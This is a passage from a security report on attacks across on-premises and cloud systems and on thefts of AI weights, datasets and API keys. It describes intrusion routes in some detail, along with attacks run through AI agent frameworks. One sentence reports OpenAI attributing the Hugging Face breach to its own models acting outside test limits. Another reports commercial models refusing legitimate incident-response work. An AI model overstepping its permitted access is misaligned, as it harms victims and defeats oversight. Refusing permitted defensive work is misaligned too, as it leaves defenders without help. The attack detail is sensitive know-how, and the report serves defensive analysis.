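General standards are more useful to ordinary organisations, and RAND ties its security levels to several of them. SL1 to SL4 correspond to the four stages of the Zero Trust Maturity Model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A zero-trust system checks every request, including those from inside the network. SL2 adds the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST. SL3 adds NIST's rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and SL4 adds the controls of FedRAMP High, part of a US programme that assesses cloud services used by government agencies. RAND does not require FedRAMP certification, so an organisation could claim to meet that part of SL4 without an outside assessment.

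Official advice on datasets is mostly about poisoned or unreliable data rather than theft. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies issued *AI Data Security*, which recommends encryption, digital signatures and records of where data came from. Signatures don't stop a thief from reading a file. The firm can still use the advice on encryption, with the limits already described for an intruder who holds valid credentials.

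Outside checks of AI security are still at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance, which suggests that the experts did not consider existing audits adequate. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth. RAND called for similar modules in 2024.

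The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states as the most important item. No single company can supply one, and Gekker and colleagues argue that AI laboratories face state threats that none of them can handle alone. The most cost-effective item was a curated collection of trusted tools and guidance, which would help a mid-sized firm more than a deterrence strategy would.

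Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit if others adopt the recommendations. RAND gave its independent reviewers the disclosure and asked them to look for signs of bias. Nevo led the 2024 report and co-wrote both 2026 documents, and three experts whom RAND consulted in 2024 co-wrote the agenda. Both the agenda and the 2024 report favour confidential computing and special hardware for weights, but because of the overlap in people, their agreement is weaker support than the same advice from two unconnected groups.

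## Case reports of attacks that crossed between on-premises systems and the cloud

RAND's experts expected an intruder with one foothold to look for better credentials. Published investigations describe how intruders did this in hybrid organisations. In the best-documented cases, they moved between on-premises systems and the cloud through accounts shared by both. Someone who learns the password to such an account can sign in to the cloud as an employee, without breaking encryption or finding a flaw in the provider's software.

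Microsoft has published the fullest accounts. Its investigators can often see both the on-premises and cloud sides of an intrusion because it makes both Active Directory, the directory many organisations run on their own servers, and Entra ID, the identity service for Azure and its online office software. They have twice described a criminal group they call Storm-0501 crossing from one side to the other. Microsoft uses the label "Storm" for groups it is still identifying.

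### How a synchronisation server joins the two sides

Microsoft's Entra Connect program copies accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID. In its first report on Storm-0501's cloud attacks, from September 2024, Microsoft explains that installing the program creates at least two service accounts. The on-premises account can replicate directory changes and modify passwords, and the cloud account writes changes into Entra ID. The accounts synchronise every few minutes, so a password an employee changes in the office soon works in the cloud too.

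The server runs unattended, so it has to store the credentials of both accounts. It encrypts them, but an intruder who controls the server can decrypt them. The intruder could then use the cloud account to set a new cloud password for any synchronised user, though Microsoft has since reduced that account's permissions. A simpler method doesn't depend on those permissions. An intruder who can reset passwords in Active Directory resets one and waits a few minutes for the server to copy it to the cloud. Copying passwords is the program's normal function, so no software update will remove this method.

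At the engineering firm, the synchronisation server would hold neither reports nor weights, so an inventory of valuable systems could easily miss it. But whoever controls the server may be able to reach both.

### Storm-0501 in 2024

Storm-0501 had been extorting money since 2021, when it attacked US school districts. Its 2024 campaign hit US government bodies, manufacturers, transport companies and law enforcement. The group got in through unpatched internet-facing servers or stolen credentials, some of them supplied by criminals who sell access. The flaws it exploited had CVE numbers from 2022 and 2023, so an organisation that met the one-month update deadline in RAND's lowest security level would probably have fixed them in time.

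The group then collected passwords from one machine, used them to enter others, and repeated this until it held administrator accounts for the whole on-premises network. It copied sensitive files to a public storage service using an ordinary file-copying program renamed to look like part of Windows.

Microsoft found two routes from there into the cloud. In one, the group located the synchronisation servers and extracted the credentials of both service accounts. In the other, it took over the on-premises account of an administrator whose cloud account had MFA switched off and held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID. Microsoft noted that the software does not synchronise passwords for such administrative accounts, but the route still worked if the administrator had used the same password for both accounts or saved the cloud password in a browser. With MFA on, the group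 would have had to tamper with it or take over a device on which the administrator was already signed in.

Once it was Global Administrator, Storm-0501 created a back door by registering its own domain as a trusted source of the signed statements used in federation. This let it sign in as any user without an MFA prompt, and changing every password in the company would not have shut it out. In some cases the group then encrypted the victim's on-premises machines and demanded a ransom, while in others it only kept the back door.

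### Storm-0501 in 2025

By August 2025, when Microsoft published a second report, the group no longer needed to encrypt victims' machines. The victim in that report was a large enterprise whose subsidiaries each ran their own Active Directory domain. The domains trusted one another, and several synchronisation servers linked them to separate tenants (a tenant is an organisation's own area within Microsoft's cloud). The report starts when the group already controlled one domain, so it does not show how the group first got in.

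Only one tenant had Microsoft's endpoint security software, which watches individual machines for signs of intrusion. Before acting, the group checked whether the software was running, and the first synchronisation server it took over did not have it. Microsoft sells this software and has an interest in stressing its absence, so the attackers' checks are better evidence that the software mattered to them.

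The group mapped the tenant's users, roles and resources from that server. It then tried to sign in as several privileged users, but every attempt failed, and multifactor authentication (MFA) protected every administrator account that had it. The group probably had the right passwords, but it could not supply a second factor or satisfy the company's access policies, which are rules about the devices and places a person may sign in from.

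The group moved through the trusted domains to a second synchronisation server, which served another tenant, and repeated its search. There it found a synchronised non-human account that held the Global Administrator role and had no MFA method registered. It reset the account's on-premises password, and the server copied the new password to the cloud. This appears to conflict with Microsoft's 2024 statement that the software excludes administrative accounts, so customers would be unwise to rely on that statement.

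When the group signed in, Entra ID prompted the group to register an MFA method, and it registered its own. Requiring MFA gives little protection to an account with no registered method, because the first person to sign in chooses the second factor. Microsoft advises organisations to make sure every privileged user has registered a method, and to create Global Administrator accounts only in the cloud, with no on-premises counterpart. The second measure alone would have blocked this route, because there would have been no on-premises password to reset.

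The group still faced a company policy that allowed access to the Azure management site only from machines joined to both directories. Several sign-ins from company computers failed before the group found a server that qualified. The policy slowed the attackers, and a security team could have noticed the failed sign-ins, but a group that already moved freely around the network was likely to find a suitable machine eventually.

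As Global Administrator, the group added a federated back door like the one from 2024 and made itself owner of all the Azure resources it could reach. It opened storage accounts to the internet, took their access keys and copied the data to its own systems. Then it deleted what it could, including disk snapshots and backups, so that the company could not restore its files. It sent a ransom demand over Microsoft Teams from an employee's account.

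Some of the company's protections against deletion worked. Azure resource locks block deletion until someone removes the lock, and immutability policies stop anyone from changing or erasing stored files for a set time. Both caused the group's deletions to fail at first. As an owner, the group could remove many of the locks and some of the policies, and it then continued deleting. An administrator can delete an immutability policy until someone makes it permanent, which probably explains why the group could remove only some of them.

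The group created a new encryption key, used it to encrypt the files in the storage it could not erase, and then deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the company could recover the key. None of these measures affected the copies the group had already taken.

### The same route at the engineering firm

The table assumes that the firm uses Azure and synchronises its staff accounts, and that an intruder follows the 2025 route.

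| What the intruder gains | What it exposes at the firm |
|---|---|
| Control of the on-premises domain | 20 TB of raw reports, the 10 TB cleaned copy, and any cloud key the transfer job keeps on an office server |
| The synchronisation account | A map of cloud accounts and roles, including who manages the storage that holds the weights |
| A synchronised Global Administrator without MFA | Control of every other cloud account |
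| Ownership of cloud resources and the storage keys | 10 TB of cleaned reports, ten checkpoints (1.4 TB), the registry and the four cloud serving hosts |
| The right to delete | All of those copies, and the backups if the firm keeps them in the same tenant |

Copying the firm's roughly 11.5 TB of cloud data at 10 Gbit/s would take about two and a half hours. An intruder who had already mapped the account could copy just the final weights in under two minutes.

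The utility's two serving hosts are the weakest copies on RAND's scale, but they are better protected against this kind of attack. The utility runs its own directory, so an attacker who controls the firm's accounts does not gain control of these hosts unless the firm's engineers have accounts there for remote maintenance.

### Storm-2949 and the direction from cloud to office

An intruder can also begin in the cloud. Microsoft (2026) described in May how a group it calls Storm-2949 used the service that lets employees reset their own passwords. The attacker starts a reset in an employee's name and persuades the employee to approve the MFA prompts, for instance by posing as IT support. The attacker then sets a new password, removes the existing sign-in methods and registers a phone of their own. Storm-2949 did this to several people, including IT staff and senior managers.

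MFA was in place, but the attackers got past it through the victims' own actions. Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant MFA for privileged accounts, which ties the second factor to the genuine site. That would help only if a weaker prompt were not enough to replace that factor through the reset process. More than one group seems to have used these methods. In September, Microsoft (2026) reported intrusions across multiple accounts since May that also combined social engineering, sign-in methods added by the attacker and bulk downloads.

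Storm-2949 downloaded thousands of files in one action from one employee's online storage and repeated the theft with every account it controlled. It then turned to the company's Azure systems, where its main target was a web application holding sensitive data. Network restrictions kept the group out, so it broke into several smaller applications around the target but found little of use. But one of the stolen accounts owned a key vault, a service that stores passwords and keys for software. In four minutes, the group changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets, which Microsoft believes included the credentials for the main application.

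The group also changed the network rules on storage accounts to admit its own IP addresses, fetched the accounts' keys and downloaded data over several days. Microsoft reports that the group tried and failed, for lack of permission, to add its own credentials to an application's identity and to read the key vault through the identity of a virtual machine it had taken over. Least privilege blocked both attempts, but the group could still get into the vault with the permissions of the employee who owned it, which were greater than the virtual machine's.

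Storm-2949 also wanted to get from the cloud into the company's internal network. It searched for documents on remote access and virtual private networks, and on the cloud machines it gathered credentials that could have helped it get in. Microsoft describes these preparations but does not report that the group reached the internal network. Some organisations set their cloud service to write password changes back to the on-premises directory. In those organisations, a fraudulent reset in the cloud would also change the on-premises password.

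### From a developer's own device to the cloud

An attacker can cross between on-premises systems and the cloud through a company computer, without using a synchronisation server. In its threat report for the first half of 2026, Google Cloud examined the theft of several million dollars from a cryptocurrency organisation in 2025. According to The Hacker News's account of the report, Google attributes the theft with moderate confidence to UNC4899, a group working for North Korea.

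The attackers persuaded a developer to download an archive, supposedly for a shared open-source project, onto a personal device. The developer sent it to a work computer over AirDrop and opened it in a code editor with an AI assistant. Malicious code in the archive installed a back door. The attackers then moved from that computer into the company's cloud, probably using sessions in which the developer had already passed MFA, so that they didn't need a second factor. They later changed the MFA setting on a gateway machine to gain further access.

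Once inside, the attackers altered the company's automated software build system so that it wrote its access tokens to the logs. One token belonged to a highly privileged machine identity. They used it to break out of a container (an isolated package in which cloud software runs) and found a database password stored unprotected in another container. They then used the database to reset passwords and multi-factor authentication settings on customers' accounts and withdrew the money.

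Engineers who tune models often download code, data and model files from strangers, so an archive offered for a joint project would not look odd at the engineering firm. The weights would also be exposed if the firm ran its serving software in containers, because an intruder who breaks out of a container can reach the host's disk. Google's advice includes phishing-resistant MFA, proper storage for secrets, and limits on moving files from personal devices to company ones.

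### Attacks that used only machine identities

Intruders can do a lot of damage without taking over any person's account. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, traced a destructive attack on an Azure customer in early June to two compromised service principals, the machine identities that applications use in Azure. The attack lasted about 18 hours. According to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026), one identity spent nearly 16 hours listing the customer's resources in more than 300 requests, about one every three minutes. The second later made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in seven minutes. An alarm set for heavy traffic would probably miss the first phase, and a responder who took 15 minutes to react to the second would find most of the accounts gone.

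Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* adds that the attackers also retrieved storage keys, and that resource locks and deletion protection blocked some of the damage. Storm-0501 had removed many such locks as an owner, but the identity in this case held the Contributor role, which can manage and delete most resources but cannot remove locks. The attackers' attempts to delete databases failed because of a version number in the requests that Azure did not support, rather than these protections.

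Investigators could not establish how the attackers got the credentials. One possible source, according to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*, was a public GitHub post in which an employee had included one identity's secret. The employee edited the post, but the secret stayed in its edit history. Microsoft (2025) had already warned that attackers find storage keys and application credentials in old versions of files in code repositories. In such cases the owner has to cancel the credential, because it can still be found in the history after the text is deleted.

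Attackers now automate the search for such secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes groups that use ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents in security tests, to look for them on GitHub. In one case the agents went from searching to stealing from a key vault in five minutes, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), which notes that this time is not an average.

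A supplier's machine identity can give attackers access to many customers at once. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an October attack through the software company ConnectWise to a group it calls Storm-0940. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group tried guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, which produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successes. It also reports that the group used stolen ConnectWise application credentials to try to enter more than 2,250 customers' tenants, and that the security firm Huntress saw sign-ins succeed at more than 300.

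ConnectWise suspended the affected services. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* explains that this was not enough because the intruders had added credentials and changed permissions inside some customers' tenants, and the supplier could not check every one. The attack spread from a supplier to customers' cloud accounts, but was not reported to have reached their on-premises systems. The engineering firm is also a supplier to the utility. If it kept a credential for updating the model there, a thief who stole it would have a route from the firm's cloud into the utility's on-premises systems.

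### What case reports can establish

Investigators can reconstruct an intrusion from sign-in records and management logs, so their reports are good evidence of the order of events and of which control failed at each point. A case report could show that MFA stopped several sign-ins at the enterprise attacked in 2025 but that the attacker got around it through one neglected account, whereas a survey could report only that the enterprise used MFA.

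These case reports don't show how often such attacks happen. A case becomes public only if the victim notices, an investigator has enough records, and the investigator's employer decides to publish. Storm-0501's victim was almost certain to notice because its files disappeared and it received a ransom demand. An owner would have much less reason to investigate if someone copied a weight file and left everything else alone. Case reports may therefore underrepresent thefts of weights.

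Case reports also tend to leave out successful defences. When MFA keeps an intruder out entirely, there is usually nothing to publish, so someone who read only case reports would underrate it. Studies that compare organisations with and without MFA are a better guide to how much it helps.

Nearly all the investigations in this section come from Microsoft and concern its own cloud, so the focus on Azure is not evidence that it is less safe than its competitors. Microsoft recommends its own security products in each report, and outsiders cannot check its accounts of Storm-0501 and Storm-2949 because it does not name the victims. However, it does disclose that attackers recovered credentials from its own synchronisation software, which a vendor might prefer not to publicise.

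### Why weights would have gone the same way

Storm-0501 and Storm-2949 stole general business data, UNC4899 stole cryptocurrency, and the June 2026 attackers mostly destroyed what they found. None of these investigations describes the theft of model weights. This reflects what the victims had and what the thieves could sell or hold to ransom, because the attack methods did not depend on the type of file.

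A storage key gives access to everything in its account, from invoices to checkpoints. Tenable, a security company, warns that Azure's Contributor role appears to give no access to stored data but lets its holder fetch these keys. An administrator of the firm's storage could therefore read the weights even if nobody meant to allow it. The size of the files would not have been much of an obstacle either, since Storm-2949 downloaded data for several days and a steady 43 Mbit/s is enough to copy all ten of the firm's checkpoints in three days.

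Storm-2949 read dozens of secrets from a key vault in minutes. A similar intruder could take the key to an encrypted file in the same way, so file-level encryption such as *CryptoTensors* would probably not stop it unless the firm released that key only to approved machines.

According to The Hacker News, the attackers behind the June 2026 intrusion have also used ransomware that searches for model checkpoints and training datasets.

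Unlike the reports, the weight file needs to be opened by very few people, so the firm could keep the checkpoints and registry in a separate cloud tenant, run by a handful of administrators whose accounts exist nowhere else. An intruder who reset a password in the office directory would then reach the cleaned reports but not the weights. The training job would still need a machine identity that can write checkpoints into that tenant, and the firm would have to make sure that identity could not read the finished model.

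## Case reports of leaked or stolen models, datasets and AI credentials

The intruders in Microsoft's investigations took whatever their victims stored. A smaller group of public cases concerns AI assets directly: model weights, training data, and the keys that let software call a paid model service. In the best-known leaks of weights, the files probably came from someone who was authorized to have them. Outsiders have usually come in through a supplier or a hosting platform and have mostly targeted keys.

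### Licensed recipients and employees

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but anyone who had downloaded the files could still share them. The largest model is about 130 GB, which takes about three hours to download on a 100 Mbit/s home connection. Every approved recipient had a complete copy, and Meta had no technical control over what they did with it.

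In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of the French company Mistral's commercial model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark helps a developer recognise its own file but doesn't stop others from running it. The engineering firm faces the same risk at the utility.

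Both leaks became public at once because the leakers wanted other people to have the models, but an employee who copies files for a new employer has reason to keep it secret. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, pasted confidential material into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to prosecutors, he did this for about a year from May 2022, while dealing with one Chinese company and founding another. Google found the uploads in December 2023, after it learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

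The charges concerned the chips, servers and software that Google uses to train and run large models, rather than any model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote their separate scale for this kind of insight. A few thousand pages of text would fit easily within RAND's egress limits. Google's discovery depended on noticing what Ding was doing outside the company.

Employees also leak credentials by accident. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), a technical employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a private key in a public GitHub repository. Anyone who found it could query at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, some of which appeared to have been tuned on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that scans repositories for secrets, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April,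 when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The repository was taken down within hours.

Two months of open access through the xAI key put both the models and the tuning data at some risk, although the key did not let its finder download weights.

### Suppliers and open-source components

When intruders break into a supplier, the customer's loss depends on what data the supplier holds, which may be little. After the November 2025 breach of Mixpanel, a web analytics company, OpenAI listed the data at risk as names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, and removed Mixpanel from its production services.

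A compromise of LiteLLM is more dangerous. This free software library lets an application call models from many companies through one interface, so it commonly holds a key for each company. In March 2026, attackers who had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner, published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials from the machines that installed them. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz wrote that attackers obtained credentials from tens of thousands of environments, which led to the next compromise. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) reports that other groups used credentials from supply-chain campaigns months after the original theft.

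Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI laboratories, said at the end of March that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. Lapsus$, a group that steals data and demands payment for it, claimed to have Mercor's files. Mercor confirmed the incident but not the group's account of what it held, which the group had an interest in exaggerating. Any theft could also affect Mercor's customers, because a company that produces training data for several laboratories may hold material that each of them regards as secret.

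Another malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on 21 October. According to HeadTopics' *October Cyberattacks Highlight Supply Chain Risks in Cloud and AI Infrastructure*, it was available for about two hours and installed a program that searched cloud environments, developer tools, browsers and AI provider accounts for credentials. Even a two-hour release matters because many automated build systems fetch the newest version of a library every time they run. The engineering firm could avoid most malicious releases by fixing the exact version its scripts install and waiting a few days before adopting a new one.

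Attackers also target running LiteLLM deployments. Wiz operates honeypots, decoy systems that attract and record attacks, that imitate LiteLLM and similar services. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on them by people who had adapted their tools to the internals of each service.

### Hugging Face and the danger of uploaded files

Platforms that host AI models process files from strangers, and in a year-long project Wiz researchers tested whether a customer could exploit this to break into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that they uploaded malicious models, escaped the containers meant to isolate those models, and reached other customers' files on all three platforms. Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, said they had accessed "millions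 of confidential AI artifacts", including models, datasets and code. The companies fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

Wiz sells cloud security and chose its own targets, so the result is weak evidence of how many platforms had such flaws. It does show that one customer could read another's private models at three large services. Hugging Face dealt with an actual intruder in the same year. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that somebody may have read secrets from Spaces, the part of the site where users host demonstrations. Hugging Face revoked the tokens it knew about, moved the secrets into a key management service and planned to retire its older, broader tokens.

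In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face through an uploaded dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the platform automatically processes uploaded datasets, and that this one exploited two flaws to run code on a processing machine. The intruder then took control of the machine itself, collected cloud and cluster credentials from it, and used them to move into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's service credentials.

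Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, public datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its software packages were clean. An altered model could have carried a back door into the systems of the many organisations that download models from the site. These checks do not establish whether the intruder read private files. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

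Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine noise, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out the order of the attack and which credentials it had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, which refused the job because the log was full of attack commands, so they used an open-weight model on the company's own machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

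Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had driven the attack, but within a week OpenAI attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

### The October and November 2026 attacks

On 30 October 2026, Wiz listed nine AI developer platforms, services on which programmers build and host AI applications, that had disclosed security incidents that month. Infobae put the list at 14 after the platform Blacksmith reported an incident on 5 November. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* gives 15 a few days later. By 23 November, companies had disclosed 20 incidents on top of the original nine, according to McCarthy and Ramati's *Agentic Attacks* (2026), written for Wiz.

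Disclosures can rise because attacks are more common or because victims are looking harder for them. Wiz alerted one of the platforms, Northflank, to its breach. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests for Wiz's incident responders tripled, which suggests that better reporting does not fully explain the rise. Wiz found no flaw common to the platforms and too little evidence to attribute the breaches to one group.

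The table lists some of the incidents that companies have published details about. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) covers OpenCode, and The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) covers Chainstack. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) covers both incidents at Fireworks AI.

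| Platform and date | How the intruder got in | What the intruder reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, found 6 October | Internal credentials | Billing details and secrets; for a few accounts, datasets and unfinished models |
| OpenCode, 16 October | Not disclosed | Users' keys to AI providers |
| Railway, 20 October | A previously unknown flaw in its build system | Stored secrets from up to 100,000 workspaces |
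| Fireworks AI, 24 October | A cloud provider that hosted its development machines | Internal data, billing details, customers' datasets |
| Chainstack, 26 October | A test dashboard that still had its default administrator password | Customers' names, email addresses and password hashes |

Railway, which hosts applications, gave the most detailed account of how an intruder moves from initial access to customers' secrets. The intruder read files on a build machine and took a credential meant for jobs such as uploading container images. An internal workflow system also accepted this credential, which exposed the histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code. With the code, the intruder found a wrongly configured identity in the deployment system and used it to reach a machine that could decrypt customers' secrets. Encryption did not protect the secrets from someone with access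 to that machine, just as it would not protect the engineering firm's checkpoints from someone using the training server's identity.

#### ARTEX

Chainstack said that its intruder used ARTEX, the agent framework that Microsoft had linked to searches for secrets on GitHub. ARTEX is open source, and programmers have made hundreds of modified copies. McCarthy and Ramati caution that the attacks attributed to it come from many unrelated operators, so the name identifies only the tool. Other attackers use similar frameworks or build their own.

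ARTEX and related tools let one operator try many routes at once. McCarthy and Ramati linked a single campaign, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried stolen credentials, public storage, sign-up pages and password resets in parallel. Nearly every request came through a different home or internet-provider address, with more than 220 addresses used against one target, so blocking addresses was almost useless. In the attempt that succeeded, the operator used stolen credentials for a code repository to get into the automated build system, and from there into the cloud.

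These agents are also easy to notice because they flood sign-in pages with guesses and often label their own accounts and files with words like "pentest". ARTEX's control console was open to the internet by default, and many operators never secured it, so researchers could read some attackers' logs. McCarthy and Ramati report that Wiz's ordinary detection rules caught the successful attack, though both work for Wiz. A patient intruder working by hand would be harder to detect and less likely to be counted.

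#### What Fireworks found later

Fireworks AI runs and tunes models for more than 10,000 companies. Its first notice, on 9 October, concerned secrets that customers had stored with their evaluation jobs. According to Infobae, the company said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that within a month, further investigation of the same breach found an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The original statement may have been accurate when Fireworks made it, three days after discovering the breach, but customers who took it as confirmation that none of these were affected would have been wrong.

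In the second breach, on 24 October, the intruder reached Fireworks' development machines in another company's cloud and ran an unauthorised job on them. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected the breach the same day and has since switched off customers' self-service dataset transfers for some jobs and moved some training to a more isolated environment. The company says it has no evidence that the intruders obtained prompts or answers from its main model-serving system, which by default does not keep them.

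Notion, which makes workplace software, had been sending users' conversations with its AI assistant to Fireworks for a feature that tells companies how their staff use AI. A breach at Fireworks exposed some of these conversations. According to UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, and Notion's developers at first thought the breach had affected only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and by 8 November Notion knew that they were. The breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces. The records mostly lacked names but contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords.

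According to Inc. Russia, Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that the theft at Fireworks included their personal data, such as dates of birth and driving licence numbers. The coding company Cursor said the intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, then used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension in Cursor's store. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, had earlier suggested a link between the theft and the extension, as preliminary information that neither company had confirmed at the time.

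The unfinished models in these cases are the closest parallel to the engineering firm's checkpoints. Their value to a thief depends on how far training had progressed, since a late checkpoint may work almost as well as the finished model and an early one may barely differ from the public model the customer started with. If the firm had tuned its model on a platform like Fireworks instead of renting its own servers, the cleaned reports would have been at risk there too.

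### Why thieves preferred keys

The intruder at Railway searched its database for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. Other attackers in the autumn wave looked for the same thing. Security researchers call the resulting crime LLMjacking, using someone else's paid access to a large language model and leaving the owner with the bill. It predates the autumn attacks by at least two years. An AI Incident Database entry based on research by the security company Sysdig describes a surge of 15,000 calls in July 2024. The reported motives included getting around sanctions and reaching models from countries where the providers don't offer them.

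Wiz tracked two keys that attackers stole through one of the affected platforms. According to Infobae, each key received a single test query 30 minutes after the theft. One then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked, until the fourth day, when it received some 800,000 calls over 30 hours. The other appeared a week later in what looked like a pool for resale and received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, or 36 a second. At list prices, the two victims' bills came to more than $100,000, roughly 4 cents per attempted call.

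Railway estimated the misuse of its customers' keys at $740,000. Greig reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw charges above $100,000 in a single day at some organisations, and up to $1 million in total before the owner cut off access. Groups have begun to specialise, with some stealing access and others reselling it.

Stolen weights would have been less useful to these thieves than keys to closed models. A platform that hosts open-weight models holds files that anyone can download free, plus customers' tuned versions, which interest few buyers. It doesn't hold the strongest closed models, but it does hold keys to them. A thief with a key needs no GPUs because the provider runs the model, while a thief with the firm's weight file would need GPUs and a buyer who wants a model that answers questions about inspection reports.

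Keys are also much easier to exfiltrate than weights. If Railway's 100,000 workspaces each stored 4 KB of secrets, the total would be 400 MB. At 1 Mbit/s, transferring it out of the network would take less than an hour, compared with 13 days for the firm's weight file. Egress limits designed around weights therefore do almost nothing to protect keys.

Some stolen access may instead be used for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenCode and another platform, CommandCode, attributed their incidents to distillation attempts. Railway suspects that buyers wanted its customers' keys for the same reason, though it has not established who ran the resale services. If so, some buyers of stolen keys are indirectly copying models without access to the weights. There is little evidence for this so far, and buyers who only want cheap access would make similar numbers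 of calls.

The owner of a stolen key can cancel it, unlike a stolen weight file. Fireworks warned its customers that deleting a key from a platform does not invalidate it, so the owner has to revoke it with the provider that issued it. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock, a security testing company, recommends a separate key for each project and a spending cap at the provider. A cap set at the engineering firm's expected monthly use would have stopped, within hours, either of the two floods that Wiz watched.

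Spending caps do not limit the damage from a leaked key that gives access to stored models. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) describes one AI company whose leaked Hugging Face tokens gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz found the tokens in a deleted copy of a code repository during a wider survey of leaked secrets. Someone with those tokens could probably have downloaded the weights as an ordinary user would. The engineering firm's registry credential also gives access to stored models, so it should have much tighter protection than the key its staff use to call a commercial model.

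### Frontier models

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or government had publicly confirmed that an outsider had stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people with access, and Miqu was an old model, according to Mensch. The unfinished models at Fireworks belonged to its customers.

The developers are not confident that they could prevent such a theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's scale, according to two people familiar with the matter. That level does not cover operations by leading states. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures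 were insufficient against sophisticated insider threats and advanced state hackers, and that it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Ynet notes that the Financial Times story contains no evidence that Chinese hackers stole either company's models.

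The lack of reports is reasonably good evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and published it. Users found LLaMA within days of the leak, and people recognised Miqu by its answers. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen a model for its own use, because a copy kept private may never be discovered. Ding's uploads went unnoticed for more than a year at a company with large security teams, and Fireworks took weeks to learn that intruders had reached models.

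A developer that discovered a theft might not announce it. Breach disclosure laws mostly cover personal data, so a developer may not have to notify anyone about stolen weights, even though a stolen list of drivers leads to 150,000 notification letters. The developer would also have to consider the effect on its customers and investors, and a government investigating the thief might ask it to keep quiet.

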